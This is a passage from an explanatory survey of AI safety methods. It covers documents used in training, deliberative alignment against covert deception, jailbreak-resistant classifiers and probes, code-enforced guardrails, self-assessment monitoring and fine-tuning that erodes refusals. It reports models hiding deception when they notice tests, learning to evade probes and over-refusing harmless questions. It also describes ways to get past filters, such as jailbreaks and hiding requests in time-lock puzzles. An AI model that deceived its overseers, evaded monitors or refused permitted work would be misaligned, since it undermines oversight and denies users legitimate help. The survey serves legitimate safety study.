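Other experiments have found that the effect of documents can be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the right action and explained why. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that chose the wrong action, while a third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

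The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions that resembled them. On tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. In conversation, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs usually did about as well as the one trained on documents about good ones, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of the subject may make misconduct more noticeable to a model.

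This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's results. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after training on the documents, whereas Anthropic's models then went through RL that rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI's documents also described choices in fictional scenarios, while many of Anthropic's explained the character the model was supposed to have. Either difference could explain why the effect lasted in one case and faded in the other.

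In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when later examples disagree with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that followed a charter that required work to be shared fairly and didn't mention cost. Another set described AIs that always chose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the model trained on each set on 8,192 assignments where the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, and tested both models on assignments where the charter called for a more expensive one.

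One version of the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, had read about the charter and followed it 90% of the time. Another had read about cheap crews and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. After the researchers replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46%.

The conflicting examples also made the charter model follow the charter less often as the extra cost of the right crew rose. Before, it had followed the charter at about the same rate whatever the extra cost, as a constraint requires. Yet in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed the change.

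Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the examples were harder to teach. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, training on documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. Gemma-3-27B's compliance rose less, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers also removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second setting, with an invented version of the Python programming language, models followed the rules missing from the examples less often as fine-tuning continued.

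RL also weakened the effect. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 percentage points after supervised examples but by only 8 after RL on the same kind of ambiguous task. When the model could reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and expect that leading developers have better methods. Their world of ships and crews is also much simpler than the situations that matter for safety. Even so, the results suggest caution about mixed training data. If 2% of the database agent's training examples showed it deleting difficult records to finish on time, those examples might affect its behavior more than a long explanation of why records matter.

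### Recalling a policy before acting

Developers can also train a reasoning model to consult a rule while it is still working out its answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this with its early reasoning models:

1. Developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant safety policy in the prompt and have the model reason about it as it answers a request.
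3. They remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model thus learns to recall the policy from its weights.
4. They continue with RL, using a reward model that can read the policies when it scores the answers.

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of a written policy and how to apply it. Earlier methods used the policy only to decide which answers were good, so the model had to infer the rules from many examples. The first model trained with deliberative alignment, o1, was better than GPT-4o at refusing disguised harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

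In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research applied the method to covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The policy banned deception, told the model to report violations and ruled out excuses such as serving a greater good. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 environments, which researchers built separately from the training tasks to ensure they were different.

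The improvement was smaller in conversations chosen to resemble real use, where the share in which the model deceived users fell from 31.4% to 14.2% after training. OpenAI warns that the two sets of figures come from different methods and are not directly comparable. One possible reason for the gap is that the model could detect when it was being tested.

When the researchers edited the model's written reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed remarks about being tested and rarer if they added them. Training against covert actions had also made the model more likely to notice tests, as had ordinary RL. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect the model behaving better because it noticed it was being tested. Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra found that later models still have this problem.

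OpenAI compares this with a person who is punished for cheating and becomes more careful about getting caught. Teaching the principles behind honesty is supposed to prevent this, but an honest model and one that has learned to hide its deception can give identical answers. The researchers relied on the model's written reasoning to tell them apart. That works only if the reasoning is an accurate record, so they urge developers not to train models to make their reasoning look good.

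### Rewarding good judgement

RL can also reward good judgement directly, without first teaching the model a policy. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, humility about uncertainty and openness to correction. In one kind of scenario, the model had to admit that a scientific result was uncertain instead of overstating it. They mixed a small amount of this data into otherwise standard RL and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of RL without it.

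The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour outside health, and training that excluded health and science still improved answers about health. The model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, but it responded to helpful instructions as well as before.

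These results weaken the claim that RL can teach only narrow habits. However, the rewards came from judgements about the model's replies before anyone had acted on them, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. The experiment therefore supports training on judgement more than training on consequences. Anthropic's warning about reward hacking also still applies, since a model that cheats less on a test may still learn to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

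### Attitudes that change together

Training a model on one kind of situation can improve its behaviour in many others, but it can also cause changes that nobody intended. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) show both effects in Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Both versions became safer across a wide range of other harms, including a category that the researchers had carefully removed from the training data.

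The models also picked up the moral outlook behind the answers. The researchers had written four sets of safe answers, three based on major ethical theories and one on the idea that AIs should be subordinate to people. A model trained on answers based on consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, later agreed more with consequentialist statements than with ones about strict moral duties, even though the training had dealt only with harassment or crime. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning selects one of them along with that character's other opinions.

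In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), Kim, Street and colleagues at Google looked for a side effect of teaching models not to present themselves as conscious. Developers have good reasons to teach this, because claims to be conscious can mislead vulnerable users. The researchers took three small models that had already been through safety training and altered their internal activity in two ways, rather than repeating the training.

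The first alteration removed the activity associated with refusing harmful requests. If x is the model's internal activity and r is a direction of length 1 that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the altered activity is

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The second alteration added a different direction, which separates text where a model says it is conscious from text where it denies it. The researchers then asked for ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much various things have minds, and compared the answers with those of 500 people in the United States.

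| Rated for having a mind | People | Original models | Refusal removed | Consciousness added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Other technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |

The original models rated animals well below the human average, and both alterations brought the ratings closer to it. For the other three groups, the original models already agreed closely with people, and both alterations made their ratings much less human-like. The survey results better support the claim that the alterations "restore" human beliefs. On 95 questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom, both alterations moved the models' answers closer to those of Americans. The altered models expressed more belief in God and an afterlife, and reported more happiness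 and more control over their lives. Their ability to reason about other people's thoughts did not change significantly.

These results show that the attitudes are connected inside the models, but they don't show that training a model to deny consciousness changed those attitudes. Removing the refusal direction is not the same as undoing the safety training, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether claims about consciousness cause the other changes. They compared one model, Llama-3-8B, before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, and the angle between the directions for attributing minds and for safety grew from 100° to 110°. But that training covered much more than consciousness.

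A lesson about the value of records could spread in a similar way, making the database agent reluctant to erase a customer's details even when the law requires it. Developers should therefore test cases where deletion is right as well as cases where it is wrong.

### Forbidden toys

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) studied a related question in children. They asked 22 preschool children to rank five toys, then forbade each child to play with their second favourite. In the mild-threat version, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe-threat version, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back. After either threat, he left the child alone with the toys for ten minutes. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart.

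No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat. After the mild threat, eight children ranked the toy lower in how much they liked it and four ranked it higher. After the severe threat, none ranked it lower and 14 ranked it higher. Aronson and Carlsmith explained that a severe threat is reason enough to stay away from the toy, but a child who obeys a mild one needs a further reason and may decide that the toy is not much fun. The textbook chapter *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* uses the experiment to illustrate a different idea, that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behavior.

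Children who like a toy less may still play with it, and the difference between the two threats was no longer statistically significant after 45 days. In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, Freedman (1965) tested later behaviour directly. Several weeks after a similar experiment, he gave children who had resisted a very desirable toy another chance to play with it, this time without a threat. Those who had resisted under the mild threat were more likely to leave it alone.

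The parallel with AI models is limited. The experimenters never carried out their threats, so the children were not learning from punishment. The children given the mild threat also had to find their own reasons for leaving the toy alone, whereas a model trained on documents and advice learns from reasons that someone else wrote.

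## Filters around deployed language models

Training on reasons can make a model less likely to help with something dangerous, but users can still get past its safety training with inputs known as jailbreaks. In early 2025, Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model's own training stopped only 14% of them. Adding filters raised the share to over 95%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

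### From written rules to a trained filter

These filters were two classifiers, one for the user's prompts and one for the model's answers. Anthropic designed them to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and built them in four steps:

1. The developers wrote a constitution, which here means a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. (The constitution that describes Claude's character is a different document.)
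2. Claude wrote a large number of example prompts and answers for each kind of content.
3. The developers translated examples into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They trained the classifiers on the results, and added a set of harmless questions from a contractor so that the classifiers would learn to leave ordinary requests alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a language model filtered by two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it. The input classifier can also catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

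People can read the constitution, but the classifiers apply whatever they learned from the examples. Their main advantage over training Claude itself is that they are easier to maintain. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the developers can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless questions. A revised version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation required. In a week-long public trial, 339 people attacked it for about 3,700 hours. It withstood the attacks for five days, but by the end four participants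 had answers to all eight questions in the trial, one of them through a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic argues that real attackers would have a harder time than the trial's participants, because the trial included an automatic grader that told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because the developers did not repair the classifiers during the week. Both points are reasonable, though a well-funded group with its own chemists could judge the answers without a grader.

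### A cheap probe and a stronger second check

The 2025 classifiers read prompts and answers separately, so they could miss harm that was apparent only from both together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer alongside its prompt. This caught more attacks but took 50% more compute, and most of their later work went into reducing that.

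Their final system has two stages. The first is an activation probe, which reads the model's internal activity. At each token t, it calculates

p = σ(w · ψ_t + b)

where ψ_t is a long list of numbers recording the activity in every layer of the model, w and b are values set in training, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm. The model has already calculated ψ_t in order to write the token, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

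The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer before it is complete. A harmful answer and a safe one may open with the same harmless sentence. If training treated every token equally, the probe would learn to rate that sentence as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe already scored as most suspicious, so the shared opening has little effect on training. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not block an answer.

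When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Here z_probe and z_classifier are the two scores before their conversion into probabilities. Combining them works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a month of traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of those that reached the second stage. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm normally leads only to a second check.

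The experiments on reward hacking also used an activation probe, which models learned to evade because training penalised whatever it flagged. Developers don't train Claude against the probe used to filter its conversations, so Claude has no such incentive to evade it. Attackers do want to evade it, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that manipulating a model's internal activity is much harder than manipulating its answers. However, a probe works only on the model whose activity it was trained to read, whereas a separate classifier can guard several models.

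### How much the classifiers improved

Red-teaming means attacking a system with the developer's permission to find its weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues used it to compare four designs. They counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack produced harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions, and each answer had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Added computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
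|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computation. The final design needs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The improvement in refusals is less clear. By the measurements in the table, refusals fell by about a third from the 2025 design, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, but this compares 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which came from a sample of 5,000 conversations in which the increase was not statistically significant.

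Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts, which was the lowest rate, but a single flaw is weak evidence for ranking the design. If it were no better than the 2025 one, and flaws turned up independently, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one flaw in that many attempts.

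The result also depends on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic has since automated some of this testing. Its goal was to build a system that could find at least as many jailbreaks as all its bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October 2026, after a comparison with that year's bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

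### Fixed rules for an agent's actions

A classifier estimates how likely something is to be harmful, so it will sometimes be wrong. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce some constraints on agents more reliably. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call these checks symbolic guardrails. For example, before an airline's AI agent cancels a ticket, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight has not left. If either check fails, the code blocks the cancellation.

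A rule enforced in code outside the model can guarantee that an action never happens, regardless of the model's output or an attacker's instructions to it. The guarantee holds only if the code is correct, the data it uses are accurate, and the agent has no other way to produce the same result. A better model doesn't provide this guarantee. In Hong and colleagues' tests on airline and similar customer service tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%, which is still far too high for an airline.

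The researchers reviewed the policies for three sets of test tasks, in customer service, in-car voice assistance and medical records, to see how many requirements code could enforce. They judged 74% of the requirements enforceable, and simple checks were enough for 95% of those. The enforceable share ranged from 94% for the car assistant to 60% for medical records, where a language model had written the policy because the original tasks had none. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One explanation is that agents get feedback on what went wrong when an action is blocked, so they can try something else.

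Four kinds of requirement resisted this treatment:

- **Manner.** A medical assistant should stay neutral in tone.
- **Accuracy.** An agent should not make up information.
- **Procedure.** An agent should ask for a customer's details before asking about the trip.
- **Common sense.** An agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires a judgement about what counts as asking.

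Developers can sometimes replace a vague requirement with a cruder one that code can check, such as blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". This makes the rule enforceable, but it will also frustrate customers who ask for their money back in other words.

A company could give the database agent a single tool that reads an old record and writes a converted copy to a new table. However the agent uses that tool, it cannot delete or blank the original orders. Code can also reject a converted record with an empty address field, but it cannot detect whether the agent invented an address to fill the field.

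This approach suits agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents and found that 61% included no safety requirements at all, while another 24% included only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". None of the tests for general-purpose agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks. A coding agent that can run any command can cause harm in too many ways to list, so companies also want filters that evaluate an action by its consequences.

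### Filters that predict consequences

A predictive filter estimates what an action would do before allowing it. The filters used to train simulated cars worked this way, and Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested one on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. Bolla gave the filter a perfect predictor, an exact copy of the robot's simulator, to measure the value of prediction without the effect of prediction errors.

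The robot's model proposes half a second of movement at a time. The filter runs the proposal in the copy and approves it if it causes no violations, such as knocking over another object or pressing too hard. Otherwise, the filter has the model generate 15 alternatives, simulates them all and chooses the one with the fewest violations. If every alternative is unsafe, the filter also tries two simple escape movements that both lift the arm.

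On two standard sets of manipulation tasks, this method raised the share of episodes without a violation by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. In one case that share rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 88% to 83%. Bolla tested the escape movements separately on one model. There, trying them whenever the first proposal looked unsafe recovered most of the gain without ranking the alternatives.

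Learned predictors did much worse. Bolla trained networks to estimate whether a movement would cause a violation, and measured how often they rated a dangerous case above a safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across all situations, the best networks scored 0.86, but so did a network that was not given the proposed movement. The best networks had learned to recognise dangerous situations, and scored only about 0.55 when ranking different movements within one situation. A similar predictor for the database agent might detect that the last day of a migration is risky without identifying which command to avoid.

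Even the exact simulator needs precise information about the world. When Bolla shifted the positions of objects by about 3 millimetres, the filter lost 70% of its benefit on one set of tasks and 34% on another. On the hardware tested, the filter was also far too slow for real use, taking 5 to 8 seconds to find an alternative when the robot needed one every quarter of a second.

For software agents, the predictor is usually another language model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four models as agents in digital workflows and simulated household tasks. Predictions that the agent could consult or ignore had mixed effects. Blocking actions with bad predicted outcomes raised safety scores in the digital workflows for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. In the household tasks, blocking raised the share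 of tasks completed safely by 12.6 percentage points for one model but lowered it for the other three. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens in the digital workflows.

The predictions missed many risks. Most actions in the recordings were safe, so a predictor could be highly accurate and still miss a large share of the dangerous ones. Several models did much worse when predicting more than one action ahead, where prediction should be most useful.

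Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with irrelevant text. For one agent, safety rose by a further 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, the agent scored 90 for safety but only 14 for completion. Some of the protection therefore came from interrupting the agent, whether or not the warning was right. They also ran each action in a sandbox first, so that the filter had its actual result, but the agent still committed violations later in the task, since the result of one step does not show what the agent will do with it.

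### A filter that learns from consequences

A filter can also learn from harmful outcomes, leaving the agent's own weights alone. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model called ReGuard to watch over other models, using reinforcement learning in a simulator. It learns to estimate

V(z) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(s_t) ]

where z is what the filter knows about the current situation and ℓ(s_t) is the distance from failure at time t, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle. V is the narrowest margin the system will pass through if the filter does everything it can to stay safe. Below zero, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard steps in when an agent's proposed action would lead to such a situation, and replaces it with an action of its own.

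Replacing an unsafe action matters because refusing to act isn't always safe. If a driving agent stops giving instructions as the car approaches an obstacle, the car will hit it. In Pandya and colleagues' driving simulation, a conventional filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever the filter refused an action. No more cars reached their destination with that filter than without it. ReGuard helped three different agents reach the destination more often, without being retrained for each one.

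When ReGuard controlled the car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77% of trials, compared with 32% for GPT-4o and 85% for a filter with perfect information. However, it flagged only 56% of the actions it could not recover from, because it overestimated its ability to rescue the car. ReGuard learns its constraints from consequences, so they may fail in unfamiliar situations for the same reasons as constraints in the agent's weights. It also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which few office tasks have.

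### One model with two sets of safeguards

Like the 5.1 versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

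This arrangement would be hard to achieve with a learned constraint alone. A model that has learned to refuse questions about viruses will tend to refuse vaccine researchers too. It could make an exception for people who say they are researchers, but anyone can type that. A company can check an organisation's identity outside the conversation and change the filter for that organisation's account. This flexibility also means that the dangerous abilities are still in the weights, and only the safeguards and the model's own refusals separate Fable's users from them.

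Filters are also quicker to correct. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?", and the safeguards passed the question to a less capable model. A few days later, the same question got a normal answer, according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The change was probably made to the filter, since retraining and retesting a large model would normally take much longer.

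The incident also shows how filters affect people with ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged at launch that the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless questions. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for the weapons classifiers, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects. Anthropic calls cybersecurity a particularly challenging area for safeguards. The same question about a weakness in a program can come from someone trying to fix it or someone trying to exploit it.

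A company can use a filter for purposes its users would not accept. One of Fable 5's original safeguards made the model less useful for developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a forum post, describes near-unanimous outrage among AI researchers outside the company. Anthropic quickly changed the policy so users who asked for such help would see that a weaker model was answering. Users cannot object to a filter they do not know about, and a hidden filter also makes it harder for researchers to tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's limits.

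### When the model judges its own conversations

Anthropic has added a check in which Claude assesses its own conversations, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After Claude answers, software adds a short instruction, hidden from the user, to assess the conversation's safety. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. It takes little extra computation because the calculations from the conversation are still in memory.

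The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that the method adds less than 2% extra computation. According to the article, Anthropic first trained Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, then used RL to reward assessments that matched the stronger model's on attributes such as category and urgency. In the first stage, only the words of the assessment counted towards the training, so Claude did not learn to imitate the harmful conversations it was assessing.

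On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. At the same rate of false alarms, the share of violations caught rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Claude also detected kinds of misuse that the researchers had left out of its assessment training. When they removed the examples of fraud, it still caught more than 80% of fraud cases.

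These rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not count harm that both missed. A 1% rate of false alarms is also too high for automatic blocking. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Among a million conversations, the system would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer each night and sends the worst accounts to its safety team. 凤凰网 reports that this exposed one customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and a group using Claude to run romance and investment scams.

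Blocking answers based on self-assessment would also have worked poorly because attackers can see which messages the system blocks and keep adjusting them. In tests, it reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%. A background assessment gives attackers no such feedback, but it comes after the answer, so it can prevent only later harm.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt clever enough to make Claude cooperate may also affect how Claude judges the conversation afterwards. A separate classifier understands less but did not take part in the conversation. O'Shei expects companies to use both, together with fixed limits that the model cannot override by argument. Anthropic likewise treats self-assessment as one layer among several, and reports that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

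Self-assessment has features of both filters and learned constraints. Claude's own weights produce the judgement, but outside software has to prompt Claude for it and people have to act on it. A conversation that Claude both completed and flagged is further evidence that a model able to recognise harm may still help with it.

### Harm in pieces and models without filters

Some harm can't be detected from any single message. The exchange classifier helps when the pieces appear in one conversation, but a person can spread a project over many conversations or several accounts. Grouping flags by customer helps with projects split across conversations only if some of the pieces look suspicious, and it does little about projects split across accounts.

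Defenders reply that evading a filter makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found this with two attacks that could get past the 2025 classifiers. The model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attacker might therefore get an answer that is too poor to use. But the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find another method that does less damage, as Cunningham and colleagues warn.

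A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers were not running on a large volume of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did no harm. But Anthropic also said that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. A learned constraint has an advantage here because it is part of the model and doesn't have to be switched on separately.

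Filters have a more basic problem when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's classifiers. The developer can no longer fix weaknesses in those copies or close a user's account. A constraint in the weights is still included in the download, although the new owner can try to train it away.

Weapons classifiers protect the public from the user, so they fail if the user controls the computer. But a permission check on a company's database protects the database from the agent, and the company can keep that check in place with any model, including one it has downloaded.

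### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some filtering problems have no efficient solution, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message behind a calculation that takes a chosen amount of time. A common version starts with a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and asks for

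x^(2^t) mod N

This means squaring x, keeping the remainder after division by N, and repeating the process t times. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everybody else has to do the squarings one after another. The maker can therefore create a puzzle quickly and set t to control how long it takes others to solve.

Ball and colleagues consider a harmful request locked inside a puzzle that takes time to solve. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ways, and the sender can encode the puzzle in the choice of wording, so the result looks like any other harmless prompt. They construct a model that has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

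Checking the answer instead of the prompt does not always help. The researchers prove that a model can exist whose harmful answers look the same as safe ones to any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model. This applies when harm is difficult to judge, as in their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the answer, as it might be with explicit instructions for a weapon.

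The theorems show that such models can exist, but they don't show that any model on sale is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by using a flaw that experts had considered theoretical.

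The main proof also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internal activity. Many separate classifiers meet both conditions, but Anthropic's probe does not meet the second. It reads Claude's activity during the answer, when a model that had solved such a puzzle would already be working on the hidden request. Self-assessment can use the whole of Claude. Either method could miss the request, and the probe may not have been trained on similar activity, but the proof does not rule out success. Ball and colleagues conclude that black-box access to a model is not enough to make it safe, which is an argument for building filters that use the model's internal activity.

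Fixed rules don't need to recognise a harmful prompt. If a rule denies a database agent permission to delete old records, the agent will still lack that permission after it decodes a hidden order to delete them.

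## Whether learned restraint lasts

Retraining an agent doesn't change the permission check on a database it uses, but it may change a constraint the agent has learned, because that constraint shares its weights with everything else the model learns. A learned constraint also has to hold during real work, when breaking it sometimes seems to be the only way to reach the goal. Researchers have tested the effect of further training since 2023. The best evidence about how models behave comes from 2026, when several models attacked outsiders during tests with a live internet connection.

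### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned chat models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, answer almost any harmful request. Ordinary datasets of helpful answers also weakened refusals, though by much less, so a customer could damage a model's safety training by accident.

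*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. The researchers compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, and found that the two differed most in the first few tokens of a reply. Even a base model usually completes a refusal if given the opening words. Safety training could therefore succeed by teaching a model little more than how to begin a refusal.

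The weakness is easy to see if we split the probability of a harmful answer in two:

P(harmful answer) = P(helpful opening) × P(continues | helpful opening)

Suppose a model begins a helpful reply to 1% of harmful requests and continues 90% of the time after that opening. It then answers 0.9% of harmful requests. If a customer fine-tunes it on data consisting entirely of cheerful, helpful replies, the chance of a helpful opening might rise to 40%. The model would then answer 36% of harmful requests, although its behaviour after the opening has not changed. If it had also learned to stop 90% of the time after a helpful opening, it would answer 4%.

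Qi, Panda and colleagues tried to teach a model this kind of recovery, using examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. The resulting model was harder to attack. They also found that refusals survived fine-tuning better when they limited how much it could change the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response.

This explanation fits refusals in conversation better than restraint in an agent. The database agent might work for fifty steps before it has to choose between deleting the records and repairing them, and by then the opening words of its first reply hardly matter.

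### Further training since 2025

Later experiments have tested more than refusals, with mixed results. Narrow fine-tuning can cause misconduct in unrelated situations, a result known as emergent misalignment. But the benefits of Anthropic's training on documents lasted through later RL that rewarded harmless behaviour.

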